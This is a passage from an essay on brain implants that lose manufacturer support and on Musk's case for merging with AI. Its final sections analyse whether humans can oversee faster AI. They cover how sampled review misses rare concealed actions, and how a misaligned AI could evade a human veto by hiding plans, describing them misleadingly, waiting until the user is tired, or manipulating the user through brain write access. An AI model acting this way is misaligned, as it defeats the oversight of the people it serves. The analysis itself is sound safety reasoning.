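Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In August 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the US company Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had used one of its headsets. Supporters of "neurorights", proposed human rights covering the brain and mind, regard the case as a landmark. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It isn't a treaty, so it gives implant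 users no enforceable claim against anyone.

None of these measures guarantees that a company will keep an implant working. Girardi's headset needed no surgery, and he wanted less involvement from the company, whereas people with orphaned implants usually want more. Privacy law might help them a little if it let them obtain their own recordings. For example, a successor to Rita Leggett's warning system could have started from her old recordings, though they would be of little use without a device to run the software on.

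### Exit plans and the money behind them

An exit plan sets out, before the first operation, when a sponsor may stop supporting a device and who will then do what. It would mainly prevent disputes like the one that began when NeuroPace, which makes the responsive epilepsy device, ran short of money and asked others to help with the care of its trial participants. According to Saver and Saver, medical centres and insurers refused to pay. The company eventually donated devices and doctors treated uninsured participants for free, while the hospitals promised only to look for free or cheaper care.

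Saver and Saver want the plan to list the safety and effectiveness results that would justify stopping, and independent experts to check any decision to stop on those grounds. They also suggest "legacy programs", which would keep support going if another company bought the technology. Such a program could have helped Second Sight's users when the company's new owners turned to other products. Outsiders can rarely compare exit plans, because fewer than a fifth of published deep brain stimulation studies describe how participants leave.

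A plan does little to protect implant users if the company that wrote it can't pay for it. Saver and Saver therefore propose that ethics committees require a bond, insurance or a separate fund before a trial starts, unless they justify a waiver in writing. An independent party can hold the fund in escrow and release the money only on agreed conditions, so the company can't spend it on something else.

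A simple calculation gives an idea of the cost. Suppose each user needs $5,000 a year for 40 years, and the fund earns 3% a year after inflation. That would pay for a $15,000 battery operation every three years and nothing more. The amount the company would have to set aside for each user is:

5,000 × (1 − 1.03⁻⁴⁰) ÷ 0.03 ≈ $116,000

The total is about $40 million for 350 users, roughly the number who received the Argus II. That is more than Second Sight earned from the device, but only about 13% of what it invested in visual prostheses.

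The sum leaves out costs that don't depend on the number of users. Someone has to maintain the software, fix security flaws and keep the test equipment running, whether ten people have the implant or ten thousand. If a small engineering team costs $2 million a year, supporting it for 40 years takes another $46 million or so:

| Number of users | Individual care, per user | Share of engineering, per user | Total per user |
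|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $116,000 | $4.6 million | $4.7 million |
| 350 | $116,000 | $132,000 | $248,000 |
| 3,000 | $116,000 | $15,000 | $131,000 |
| 1 million | $116,000 | $46 | $116,000 |

The $2 million is only an illustration, but any fixed cost would be highest per person in the smallest groups, and early BCI trials involve very small groups. One organisation could support several orphaned devices with shared staff, although each device would still have its own code and parts.

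A shorter promise would be much cheaper. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* (Johnson, Dosenbach and colleagues, 2024) describes a proposal to guarantee maintenance after a trial for, say, five years. On the same assumptions, five years would cost about $23,000 per user, excluding engineering. Participants would have time to persuade an insurer to pay, wait for FDA approval or find another treatment. But someone whose device never won approval could still lose maintenance when the five years ended.

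Insurance could also lower the cost, because most companies would not fail right away and some would never fail. If each maker had a 2% chance of ending support in any year, and an insurer paid the $5,000 a year from then on, the expected cost at the start would be about $31,000 per user. With a 5% yearly risk, it would be about $59,000. The insurer would add its own expenses and profit, and it would need large reserves because several BCI companies might fail in the same year if investors lost interest in the field.

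Money would have helped the BROADEN participants who couldn't afford maintenance, but it would have done less for Argus II users once Second Sight had lost its experts. Saver and Saver accept that a fund may not be able to buy support for a device that nobody else understands. In that case it would at least pay for the standard alternatives, if any exist.

### Code, keys and the right to use them

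Escrow can also hold what an engineer would need to take over support for a device. The people with Autonomic Technologies' headache implant needed access to its software as much as they needed money. A useful deposit would include the source code and build tools, which the FDA already advises makers to preserve, along with the design of the clinician's programming unit and a licence that lets someone else use everything. An outside engineer should try to rebuild the software from the deposit every year, because a missing file could make the rest useless.

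The signing key needs more protection than the code. The company could split the key among three organisations so that none of them can use it alone. Suppose the key is the number 7. The company draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives a hospital the point (1, 10), a patients' group the point (2, 13) and an escrow agent the point (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the key where it crosses the vertical axis, at 7. One organisation alone can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

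Adi Shamir published this method in 1979. Real versions use very large numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, and newer methods let the holders sign an update together without reassembling the key. The method would protect patients from one dishonest holder and from the loss of one share, but not from two holders who colluded.

The conditions for release matter as much as what is in escrow. An escrow agent that had to wait for bankruptcy would have released nothing to Second Sight's users, because the company avoided it. A better condition would be the company's failure to provide support, such as leaving an urgent medical question unanswered for a set number of days. The agent should also act while some engineers can still explain their work.

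Since 2021, an exemption from US copyright law has allowed people to bypass software locks to repair medical devices. The exemption has to be renewed every three years, and it doesn't require a company to hand over its code, parts or signing key. An implant that accepts only signed software will therefore still reject a legal repair made without the key. A stronger right-to-repair law could require companies to release the code, parts and key when they end support. It would also need to make someone responsible for the safety of repairs, because a mistake in a brain implant can do far more damage than one in a phone.

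### Shared parts and a public record

Shared technical standards would make users less dependent on one supplier. If all companies used the same batteries and connectors, a surgeon could replace a failed part with one from another maker. Pacemakers already work partly this way. Standard connectors let surgeons combine one company's lead with another's generator, though each company still has its own programming unit.

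Saver and Saver recommend that the industry develop standards for neural implants, which are still at an early stage. Batteries and connectors seem a sensible place to start. Electrodes and decoders are still changing quickly, and standardizing them now might lock in a poor design. A shared radio protocol would let clinics read more devices, but a flaw in it could expose all of them to attack. Standards also can't help people who received their implants before the standards existed.

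A registry would record who has which implant and what has gone wrong with it. Saver and Saver propose a compulsory registry with a public, searchable list of problems and recalls. They also want doctors to be required to report unexpected harm. A registry can't repair an implant, but it could have been used to tell Argus II users directly that the manufacturer was failing, instead of leaving them to hear it from a therapist or a reporter. It would also show how often support ends, which insurers would need to know to set a fair price. The public part would have to leave out patients' names and contact details.

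Starting with smaller trials would reduce the number of people who need any of these protections. The FDA doesn't clearly require a short study with a few participants before a large one. Saver and Saver think it should, partly because of BROADEN.

### Should neural implants have special rules?

Saver and Saver are wary of going much further than this. They argue that rules written only for neural implants could make the devices more expensive to develop than other treatments, so that companies would invest elsewhere. Some patients would then never receive a useful device, and nobody would report on them as Strickland and Harris reported on Argus II users. This worry is reasonable, because on the illustrative figures above, a 40-year fund would cost more per user than Second Sight earned per Argus II.

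They also doubt that neural implants are so unusual. Pacemakers and breast implants stay in the body for years too. Depression drugs and steroids can change someone's personality, and patients in many kinds of trial forget what they agreed to. People with artificial limbs may feel that the limb is part of them. If all these patients can lose something they depend on, it is hard to explain why only those with neural implants should have a guarantee. Some volunteers may also prefer a trial with no later support to no trial at all. In one interview study they cite, some participants thought it fair to share the costs if the researchers had warned them.

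Foulkes and colleagues take the opposite view and call disputes over brain implants sui generis (in a class of their own) because of a combination of features. Participants are usually very ill and have run out of other treatments. They have had brain surgery, they need specialists to keep the device running, and they may end up worse than before if it stops. Having a stimulator can also exclude them from later trials of better treatments. Foulkes and colleagues also think that abandoning participants could slow research because fewer people would volunteer. Each side warns that the other's approach would hold the technology back, but neither estimates by how much.

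The Amgen cases fit the second view better than Saver and Saver suggest when they use GDNF as an example of a lost treatment that lacked the permanence of an implant. The patients had implanted pumps, so they had much in common with people who have a stimulator. Their cases show that the law should look at more than whether a product is a drug or a device.

The practical disagreement is smaller than the theoretical one. Saver and Saver want funded exit plans for every technology that could leave people abandoned, including those unrelated to the brain. A rule could apply whenever a treatment is hard to remove, only its supplier can maintain it, and stopping it may cause serious harm. Most neural implants and some other treatments would meet that test, but a headset that the user can take off would not.

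Small companies would still need some relief from the cost. If a committee insisted on full funding for a first trial with ten participants, the trial would probably never happen. The written waiver that Saver and Saver propose would let it go ahead. But its participants would have the least money set aside for them, even though they would be testing the least proven device from the company most likely to fail.

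## How far do medical cases apply to healthy people merging with AI?

The people who lost support for their implants were patients, mostly in small groups. Using their experience as a warning about merging with AI takes an argument by analogy:

1. Small groups of patients lost support for their implants for identifiable reasons.
2. Merging with AI would reproduce those reasons.
3. So people who merged with AI would face the same loss.

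The cases support the first step well, but the second is more doubtful. Some companies had too few customers to cover their costs, which billions of users might fix. Other companies changed their plans, and users in all the cases struggled because nobody else could maintain the device and giving it up meant surgery. More customers would not necessarily solve these other problems.

### Cochlear implants and the effect of a large market

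Cochlear implants, which have more than a million users, are the best evidence that a large market helps keep implants supported. The part inside the head can stay there for decades while the user replaces the processor worn outside. According to AudiologyOnline's *Cochlear Americas Announces New Nucleus® Freedom™ Sound Processor Compatibility* (2008), the Australian company Cochlear made its newest processor work with every earlier generation of its Nucleus implants that year, so people with older implants could use it without another operation.

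Each processor does eventually lose support. Cochlear's *Device basics* page gives release and discontinuation dates of 2009 and 2019 for the Nucleus 5, 2013 and 2023 for the Nucleus 6, and 2016 and 2025 for the Kanso. Support for the Nucleus 7, released in 2017, ended in the United States on 31 January 2026. At that rate, someone with an implant for 40 years would use four or five processors.

Cochlear (2024) told clinicians 20 months in advance that it would stop repairing the Kanso, whereas Second Sight's users had to learn of the company's collapse from other people. When Cochlear retired the Nucleus 7 processor, it continued to repair and replace it for people with the CI22M, an older implant that doesn't yet work with any newer processor.

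Most other US users can no longer get a Nucleus 7 repaired once its warranty runs out. They need a new processor, and most commercial insurers want a clinic's notes explaining why. A large market keeps the supplier in business, but each user still has to get the next model paid for.

That was impossible for some families in India. *Disability Justice as Part of Structural Competency* (Friedner, 2023) describes a government programme that has provided cochlear implants to children below the poverty line since 2014. Friedner, an anthropologist who has cochlear implants, tells some of the families' stories in *Who Pays the Price When Cochlear Implants Go Obsolete?*, published in SAPIENS. One boy in Delhi received his implant at four, and by eight he was keeping up with his classmates. Then the manufacturer began writing and phoning to say it would stop servicing his processor, a basic model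 designed for developing countries. The family would have to buy a "compulsory upgrade".

Another father said his daughter could no longer hear because her device had become obsolete. She had stopped going to school because she couldn't follow the lessons. Medical experts had told parents that an implant was their child's only chance of a full life, and had not told them about Indian Sign Language. Friedner calls this "planned abandonment". The manufacturers were still in business. One of Friedner's old processors, obsolete in the United States, could have kept a child in Delhi hearing.

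### When another company takes over

A large market also gives competitors a reason to rescue each other's customers. On 1 March 2022, Danish-owned Oticon Medical wrote to people with its cochlear implants. It had withdrawn unused implants from hospitals because a few had turned out not to be airtight and watertight. Its *Notification of Expected Return to Market* (2022) said that "lifelong support" was among the company's highest priorities. Eight weeks later, the company's owner, Demant, announced that it was leaving the hearing implant business.

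Cochlear (2022) agreed to buy Oticon Medical from Demant and support its more than 75,000 users. To satisfy the UK's competition regulator, Cochlear had to leave out the bone conduction devices, which send sound through the skull. It took over the cochlear implant business, which had about 20,000 users, in May 2024 for a headline price of zero, according to HHTM's *Cochlear Completes Acquisition of Oticon Medical’s Cochlear Implant Business from Demant* (2024). Demant sold the rest of Oticon Medical to the investment company Impilo in March 2026, according to HearingTracker's *Demant completes divestment of Oticon Medical*.

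This is a much better outcome than Argus II users had. Cochlear already had the expertise, and the 20,000 people it took on are worth having as customers because they will probably need new processors for the rest of their lives. But Medical Device Network quotes Cochlear's chief executive as saying that the company would repair the old devices "for as long as feasible" and move the "vast majority" of users to its own technology, which leaves some people out.

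The PRIMA retinal implant found a buyer even though it had no large market. Its French developer, Pixium Vision, had tested it in patients before running out of money, and Science Corporation bought the technology in 2024. In November 2026 Science raised $400 million, partly to sell PRIMA in more countries, and Dina reports that the deal valued the company at $3.5 billion. Second Sight's successors mainly wanted Orion, but Science wanted the device that patients already had, so it had a commercial reason to care how the existing implants performed. A rescue is most likely when the buyer plans to sell the same device that patients already have.

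Companies that offered to merge people with AI might also be richer than Second Sight ever was, which would make bankruptcy less likely. But Demant was not bankrupt when it chose to leave the hearing implant business. A rich company can abandon a product that no longer fits its plans, and a brain interface might be a small part of an AI company's business.

### Would a design without electrodes be easier to leave?

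If Merge Labs' planned ultrasound device sat outside the head, a user could take it off and change its battery without surgery. A competitor's headset might also work just as well.

The proteins that the company wants to add to neurons are harder to remove. The company would probably deliver them by gene therapy, which often uses a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions into cells. Neurons rarely divide, so they can keep making the proteins for years after a person stops using the headset. The first dose also usually leaves antibodies that can block a second dose of the same virus, so a person who received an early version of the protein might be locked into it and unable to get a better one.

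Before calling such a design reversible, its makers would need to show that users could switch the proteins off, that the proteins would do no harm if they stayed in place, and that a rival's device could use them. In the announcement of its investment in Merge Labs, OpenAI does not discuss how a user would stop using the technology.

### Less to gain from surgery, and perhaps less to lose

Healthy people have less to gain from brain surgery than patients do, and they might also lose less if they later had to give up the implant. When some of the threads in the implant of Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first user, came loose, it looked at first as if surgeons would have to remove the device. Saver and Saver recount that he said it was "very, very hard to give up all of the amazing things" he could do with it. Later changes let him keep it.

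A healthy person who lost support for their implant could still use a phone with their hands, and would not have depression or cluster headaches that could return. If the implant only recorded brain activity and could safely stay in place when switched off, its user would again have an ordinary healthy brain.

How much a healthy person would be harmed by losing an AI implant depends on whether they can still manage without it. The girl in Friedner's account had built her schooling around hearing and had no sign language to fall back on. Someone who merged with an AI in childhood might never learn to plan, write or calculate alone, and an adult could lose those skills over 20 years. Losing the device would then leave them seriously disabled, even though they had no illness when they received it.

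A cochlear processor gets about ten years of support, far longer than most AI models. AI implants could partly handle this faster turnover as Cochlear does, by keeping the connection to the implant the same while everything outside the head changes. But a new cochlear processor still delivers sound, whereas a new AI could give its user different advice even if it used the same connection.

### If everyone loses support at once

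The failures described so far affected at most a few thousand people each. Suppose a billion people have merged with AI, and each supplier has a 2% chance of ending support in any year. With 100 suppliers of equal size, two would fail in an average year, leaving 20 million people without support. With a single supplier, the long-run average would be the same, but nobody would lose support in most years, and about once every 50 years all billion people would lose it at once.

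Nobody could replace that many devices quickly. If just 1% of those users needed their implants removed, 1,000 surgical teams each doing 500 operations a year would need 20 years to finish.

Having many suppliers would help, but implant markets tend to have few. Australia had only four suppliers of cochlear implants before Cochlear bought Oticon Medical's business, according to Business News Australia's *Cochlear acquires Demant’s hearing implant business after clearing competition hurdles*. Each takeover that rescues some users also reduces the number of suppliers. Even if there were many suppliers, they could all fail together if they relied on the same AI model or cloud service.

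Governments would be very reluctant to let a company close if hundreds of millions of people depended on it to think. They might rescue it, as they have rescued large banks. The few hundred Argus II users had no such influence. Mass adoption could therefore make permanent abandonment less likely, but it could also make a sudden interruption far more damaging.

### Pressure to join

Nobody with an Argus II needed it to keep up with rivals who had one. A healthy worker might feel differently about merging with AI. Suppose two people compete for promotion, and the risk and trouble of an implant cost each user 4 points. If only one of them gets the implant, that person gains 10 points from the advantage and the other loses 10. If both get it, the advantage disappears:

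| | The rival stays unmerged | The rival merges |
|---|---|---|
| You stay unmerged | 0 | −10 |
| You merge | 10 − 4 = 6 | −4 |

You and your rival are each better off merging, whatever the other does. But if you both merge, you each end up 4 points worse off than if neither of you had. If merging made people more productive as well as more competitive, and this gave each user another 5 points of real benefit, you would both end up 1 point better off than if neither of you had merged.

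People's consent still counts when they feel pressure to get a degree or a smartphone, but they can throw away a phone, and buying one doesn't require surgery. Informed consent also assumes that refusing leaves a person roughly where they were. In this example, a person loses 10 points by refusing once the rival has merged, or by leaving later, so a company could offer poor terms and still find plenty of customers.

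The pressure on workers to get implants would last only while a person working with an AI did better than an AI alone. niplav argues that once AI surpasses people at most of the skills a task needs, the human partner becomes the bottleneck, and teams that include people may lose to AI alone. Employers would then have no reason to prefer merged workers. Demand for the implants might collapse, leaving people with devices they had accepted mainly to keep their jobs.

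### Could brain interfaces make a dictatorship permanent?

Rafferty (2020) argues in *A new x-risk factor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that brain interfaces could help a totalitarian state last forever. An x-risk, or existential risk, is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

Dictators can't see who secretly opposes them. The argument is that a device with read access could reveal dissent before anyone acted on it, and one with write access could punish disloyal thoughts with pain or produce loyalty directly. A state that controlled such devices would have little to fear from its own people, and nuclear weapons would deter invasion. Free countries would still occasionally become dictatorships, as they do now, but they would never become free again.

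The effect of that last step is easy to calculate. If a free country has a yearly chance f of becoming a dictatorship and can never return, the expected share of countries still free after T years is:

share still free = (1 − f)ᵀ

Rafferty notes that democracies have rarely lasted more than a few centuries. If f is 0.5%, which gives an average life of 200 years, 61% of countries would still be free after a century but only 8% after five centuries.

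Rafferty also estimated the chance of a worldwide, permanent dictatorship of this kind within 100 years, by multiplying five probabilities:

| Step | Cautious estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Companies develop suitable devices and many people use them | 70% | 85% |
| At least one country uses them to control its people | 30% | 70% |
| Such regimes come to dominate the world | 5% | 10% |
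| They reach practically everyone | 90% | 95% |
| They last indefinitely | 90% | 95% |
| All five | about 0.9% | about 5.4% |

For comparison, the economist Bryan Caplan had put the risk of a lasting global dictatorship at 5% over 1,000 years, or about 0.5% a century if spread evenly. Rafferty was highly confident only that the estimates were within a factor of 100, so the cautious figure could range from about 0.01% to 85%. The table is more useful for showing what the argument assumes than for measuring the danger.

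The argument assumes above all that the devices can reliably read complex thoughts and precisely change them in most of the population. Today's BCIs decode attempted movements and speech, usually after training on one cooperative person. Rafferty (2021), a journal version of the argument, accepts that cochlear implants are very unlikely to pose any such risk. A commenter on the forum post, who had looked into the question at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected human-level AI before this kind of mind control and so thought the 70% estimate was too high. Since then, AI has advanced enormously while BCIs have reached very few people, which supports the commenter's view. However, the commenter also thought the 5% estimate for the third step was too low, since one state could come to dominate by outgrowing the others.

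Other replies concern whether the regime would last. Rulers die or change their minds, and successful revolts usually need part of the elite to switch sides. Rafferty suggests that a dictator could put implants in the elite too, but whoever controlled the devices could turn on the ruler. People might also learn to think disloyal thoughts in ways the software didn't recognise.

Free countries could also use the technology to protect themselves. Soldiers could prove they meant their oath to the constitution, and leaders could prove they were keeping a weapons treaty. If this cut each country's yearly chance of becoming a dictatorship from 0.5% to 0.05%, 78% of them would still be free after 500 years. But a test of a general's loyalty to the constitution could also be used to check citizens' loyalty to the president, so the outcome would depend on who controlled the technology first.

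The danger would remain even without surgery. Conduit, a company trying to develop telepathy, records brain signals from outside the skull while people talk to an AI. The blogger Nicholas Decker thinks a working version would be "the greatest aid of totalitarianism ever invented", though he doubts it will work. A headset gives a state fewer ways to alter thoughts than an implant with write access, but it could be enough for surveillance if the state made people wear it.

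The argument is speculative, but it bears on Musk's case for merging because such a state would need the very devices he wants billions of people to have. Rafferty points out that even if merging did reduce the danger from AI, other measures might do so without creating this second danger.

### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from the medical cases | Does it apply to merging with AI? |
|---|---|
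| A promise of lifelong support lasts only as long as the company's plans | Yes, with any design. Oticon Medical's users had a large market and still changed supplier |
| Users depend on whoever controls the software | Yes, with any design, because the AI would run on a company's servers |
| People need a way to manage without the device | Yes, and most of all for anyone who starts in childhood |
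| Replacing or removing a device can mean dangerous surgery | Only with implants. A gene therapy would need its own test of reversibility |
| Batteries, leads and scarce surgeons limit how long a device lasts | Only with implants |
| Too few customers can make support unaffordable | Not to a mass market, though it does to the first users |
| Losing the device brings back an illness | Not to healthy people, though they may lose skills or suffer if stimulation stops suddenly |
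| A failure harms a few hundred or a few thousand people | No. One failure could affect millions |

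## Would a person joined to a more capable AI still be in control of it?

Even if a brain interface never lost support and no hacker could break into it, the case for merging would still depend on its first four premises: AI will surpass unaided people, people will be excluded because they communicate too slowly, a faster link would fix that, and an AI joined to a person would serve that person's aims.

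The first is easy to accept. AI already beats people at many tasks, and if it never surpassed them more generally, nobody would need to merge with it to keep control. The other three are much more doubtful.

### How fast can people think?

Musk's plan assumes that people have far more to say than they can type or speak. Zheng and Meister (2024) dispute this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. The two Caltech biologists reviewed measurements from most of the past century and concluded that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

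An advanced typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, which gives:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The typist's fingers might be what limits the rate, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. It takes about 65 bits to specify one arrangement of the cube. In one record performance the inspection took about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Competitors tend to spend about as long studying the cube as solving it, whereas studying should take far less time if slow hands were the limit.

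The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. The same paper lists 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech, and the estimates vary partly because researchers differ in how much they subtract for predictability. But even 50 bits per second is far below the trillion that Musk expects of a machine. Zheng and Meister call the belief in a much faster inner life "the Musk illusion". They predict that Musk could just use a telephone, because his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second.

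The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people upright and walking, and that including them would make the total far higher. He still found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter here because supervising an AI is a conscious task.

### What brain interfaces achieve now

The fastest implants are still slower than ordinary conversation. Casey Harrell, the man with ALS who used a speech BCI at home for more than 3,800 hours, averaged about 56 words a minute, and two other systems averaged 78 and 62, according to *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026). Devices worn outside the skull are slower still. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that people pointed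 at targets more than ten times as efficiently with a mouse as with Brainfingers.

The table converts the word speeds to bits using Zheng and Meister's figures for English. The pointing tests use a different formula, so those two rows are only roughly comparable with the rest.

| Method | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing with the Brainfingers BCI | | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Handwriting decoded from an implant | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
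| Harrell's speech implant | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
| Pointing with a mouse | | 5 to 6 |
| Fastest speech implant in the article | 78 words a minute | 6.5 |
| Advanced typist | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Narrator reading aloud | 160 words a minute | 13 |

These speeds are still rising. In November 2026 a team in Shanghai announced that a woman with ALS could communicate in Mandarin through two implants, one of which picks up the signals behind the language's tones. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) reports about 80 characters a minute when she tried to speak aloud and, with somewhat lower accuracy, 110 when she spoke silently. The silent method was over a third faster, which slightly supports Musk's argument, but the result comes from one patient and his argument requires a gain of many thousandfold.

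Harrell's figures also suggest that faster decoding alone would add little. He communicated 1.9 million words in nearly two years. At 56 words a minute, that takes about 565 hours, or 15% of the time he used the device. An infinitely fast decoder could have saved him only those 565 hours, because he spent the rest of the time doing something other than producing words.

### Why more electrodes might not mean faster thoughts

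A better implant could still pick up much more brain activity. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) separates three things that people often call bandwidth: how many signals the device records, how much a computer can decode from them, and how much of that the user would confirm as their own message. Progress on the first two doesn't guarantee the same progress on the third.

Someone about to answer a question may have several replies in mind, including a rude one they are holding back. A very good decoder could detect them all. Sending them all would transmit more information per second, but most of it would not be what the person meant to say. If the decoder waited for the person to choose, it could go no faster than they decide. Jiang therefore expects large gains at first, especially for paralysed people, and much smaller ones later.

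Jiang also gives an evolutionary reason for doubting that a much faster stream of intentions exists. Mammals' brains have grown several thousandfold over evolution, but the timing of their main rhythms has hardly changed, possibly because muscles work at much the same speed in all mammals and the brain has to keep time with the body it controls. This is suggestive at best, and Jiang accepts that all the existing measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies, so a faster inner stream remains possible. If researchers found one, premise 3 would be much more plausible.

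Matt Angle, who runs the BCI company Paradromics, accepts that people make decisions at 10 to 50 bits per second but still wants faster implants. He compares an implant to a police speed camera in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. A number plate contains very little information, but the camera needs a sharp picture to read it. Similarly, a BCI may need to record a lot of brain activity to recover one simple intention.

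Angle also argues that people want experiences as well as results. In his example, a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. The decision takes only one bit of information, so a robot could throw the ball for a player who just thought "left", but most of the fun would be gone. Angle has a commercial interest in high-speed implants, but his argument is a good reason to build them for people who have lost movement or sight. High-speed implants do not help someone who has to check what an AI is doing, because checking depends on how fast that person can understand and decide.

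### How much of an AI's work could a person check?

Control also depends on how much of the AI's output the person can read. Someone who reads 250 words a minute while supervising AI agents that together write 100,000 words a minute of plans, code and messages can read only 0.25% of what they write. An interface that doubled the person's reading speed would raise this to 0.5%, but the share would fall back to 0.25% once the agents doubled their output.

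niplav makes the same point about any interface that speeds people up by a fixed amount. If the person becomes k times faster and the AI's output doubles n times, then:

share the person can read = (250 × k) ÷ (100,000 × 2ⁿ)

| How much faster the person reads | Share they can read at first | Doublings of AI output before it falls back to 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5% | 1 |
| 10 times | 2.5% | 3.3 |
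| 100 times | 25% | 6.6 |
| 400 times | 100% | 8.6 |

A person who read 400 times faster, at 100,000 words a minute, could read everything the AI produced. If the AI's output doubled every year, the share they could read would fall back to what it was before the speedup in under nine years. The yearly doubling is an assumption, but any steady exponential growth eventually overtakes a one-off improvement.

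Reading a sample of an AI's output can work well as a check, just as an auditor checks a sample of a company's invoices. If an AI makes the same sort of mistake in 400 separate passages, someone who reads a random 0.25% of its output has a 63% chance of seeing at least one of them. Doubling the reader's speed helps substantially, because reading 0.5% raises the chance to 87%.

Sampling is much worse at catching something that happens once. If the AI writes a single message that gives away a password, the reader's chance of seeing it rises only from 0.25% to 0.5%. An AI trying to hide what it was doing would also have good reason to do it rarely and make it look dull.

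A second AI could read all of the first AI's work and tell the person what matters. This is probably the only practical way to supervise so much work. But the person then depends on the second AI to be honest and competent, and a brain interface gives them no new way to check whether it is.

### What happens when a person must approve each step

If the person reads only a sample, the AI can carry on without waiting. Requiring it to get permission before every step would give the person more control but slow the pair down.

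If a job has 100 steps and an AI can do each in one second, the AI alone would finish in 100 seconds. If a human partner spends 20 seconds before each step understanding the proposal and deciding, and another 10 seconds communicating with the machine, the pair would need 3,100 seconds, or about 52 minutes.

A perfect brain interface would remove the 10 seconds of communication. The pair would then finish in 35 minutes, which is a useful improvement but still 21 times as long as the AI takes alone. If a new model worked ten times as fast, it would finish alone in 10 seconds, while the pair would still need more than 33 minutes, about 200 times as long. Almost all of that time is the person thinking, which the interface doesn't speed up.

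The 20 seconds might grow. niplav points out that a more capable AI may work with concepts that people don't have, which somebody or something has to translate. A chess player can approve a move in a familiar opening at once, but may need an hour to understand why a computer suggests sacrificing the queen, and may never understand it.

The delay puts anyone who keeps the human step at a disadvantage against rivals who drop it. Zheng and Meister note that AIs may play people in tournaments of the video game StarCraft only if they act no faster than people do. No organiser imposes such a limit on businesses or armies. Zheng and Meister expect people eventually to leave some activities to machines altogether. Once nobody drives, they suggest, engineers could redesign the roads for machines that think much faster than people, and people would be wise to keep off them.

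Governments could pass a law that requires human approval for certain decisions, such as launching a weapon or moving a large sum of money. If everyone obeyed it, nobody would lose by waiting for approval. Such a law might well be worth having, but it would protect human control just as well if the person gave approval by pressing a button rather than through an implant. It would also undercut premise 2, because people would still have a say despite communicating slowly.

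The pair could save time if the person approved only the important steps. But if the AI decides which steps are important, the person controls only the steps it asks them to approve.

### Why a connection doesn't give an AI its user's aims

All of this would matter less if the AI's goals matched its user's. A person can leave a trusted colleague alone for a week without losing control of anything important. Premise 4, the weakest of the four, is therefore also the most important.

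A brain interface could give an AI very detailed information about what the user wants. But the AI could have that information without sharing the user's goals, just as a con artist may understand a victim better than the victim's friends do and still work against the victim. An AI's goals depend mainly on how its developers trained it, and connecting it to someone's brain afterwards doesn't change that.

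The AI could keep learning from the user's brain after they were connected. In one of niplav's sketches, it pursues whatever outcomes get the highest ratings from the person's brain activity. Changing the person might then be an easier way to get high ratings than improving their life, as with the stimulator that learns to make a depressed woman content.

An AI with different aims would also have a reason to get round its human partner. Say it has a plan worth 100 points by its own standards, and a second-best plan worth 40. It expects a 30% chance that the person will veto the first. Its expected score is:

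0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82

The AI would score 100 without the veto, 18 points more than with it. If it recognizes that the veto lowers its score, it has a reason to use any way around the veto that loses it fewer than 18 points, even if it doesn't dislike the person or care about its own survival. It could hide the plan, describe it misleadingly, or wait until the person was tired.

If the AI shared the person's aims, it would have a reason to keep the veto. The 100 would be its best guess at how good the plan was for the person, and a veto would be evidence that it had guessed wrong. niplav concludes that merging can help only if the AI already has the right aims or doesn't push a goal as far as it will go.

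niplav's argument assumes an AI that always tries to get as much as possible of whatever it values. Today's models may not work like that, and some future AI might be quite happy to be interrupted. But an AI like that would also be safe to work with through a screen and keyboard. The merger would have added speed, and the safety would have come from somewhere else.

Strad hopes that making an AI part of us would tie its motives to ours, and also finds some comfort in the thought that people might feel they were getting to go along for the ride. Angle, writing about robots that help paralysed people, says that people want to be the driver. A person who was only along for the ride would not be in control, and might fare well only if the AI's goals were good.

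### Does the brain already contain a merger like this?

The best-known argument that a smarter layer would serve an older one is Urban's comparison with the cortex and the limbic system. The cortex is much better at planning, yet much of its planning goes toward satisfying the limbic system's desires for food, comfort and company. Perhaps an AI would serve both in the same way.

The two parts of the brain benefit from cooperating, though. They evolved together in one body, and both die if it starves. A cortex can't copy itself or move to another head. Musk's AI would share very little of what happens to its user, because it would run in the cloud, where it could outlive the user or work for someone else, and its developers could replace it.

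Even within the brain, the relationship between the limbic system and the cortex is not very reassuring. People diet, take contraceptives and stay up late to finish work. In each case the part of the brain that plans frustrates an evolved urge, often through cleverness, such as not buying biscuits. At other times the urge wins. If people are to the AI as the limbic system is to the cortex, they can expect it to satisfy some of their wishes and cleverly frustrate others.

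A closer parallel would be an artificial extension that worked like brain tissue and came into use gradually over many years. A person might plausibly keep their values as their mind expanded into it. But nobody knows how to build one, and today's commercial AI models are not much like brain tissue.

### How write access could help an AI manipulate its user

A misaligned AI connected to a screen has to persuade its user with words and pictures. People have had a lot of practice at resisting such persuasion, because other people have always tried to manipulate them. niplav argues that people have no comparable defence against signals that arrive directly in their neurons. Write access to the brain would therefore give the AI a new way to get round a person's veto, by making them less inclined to use it.

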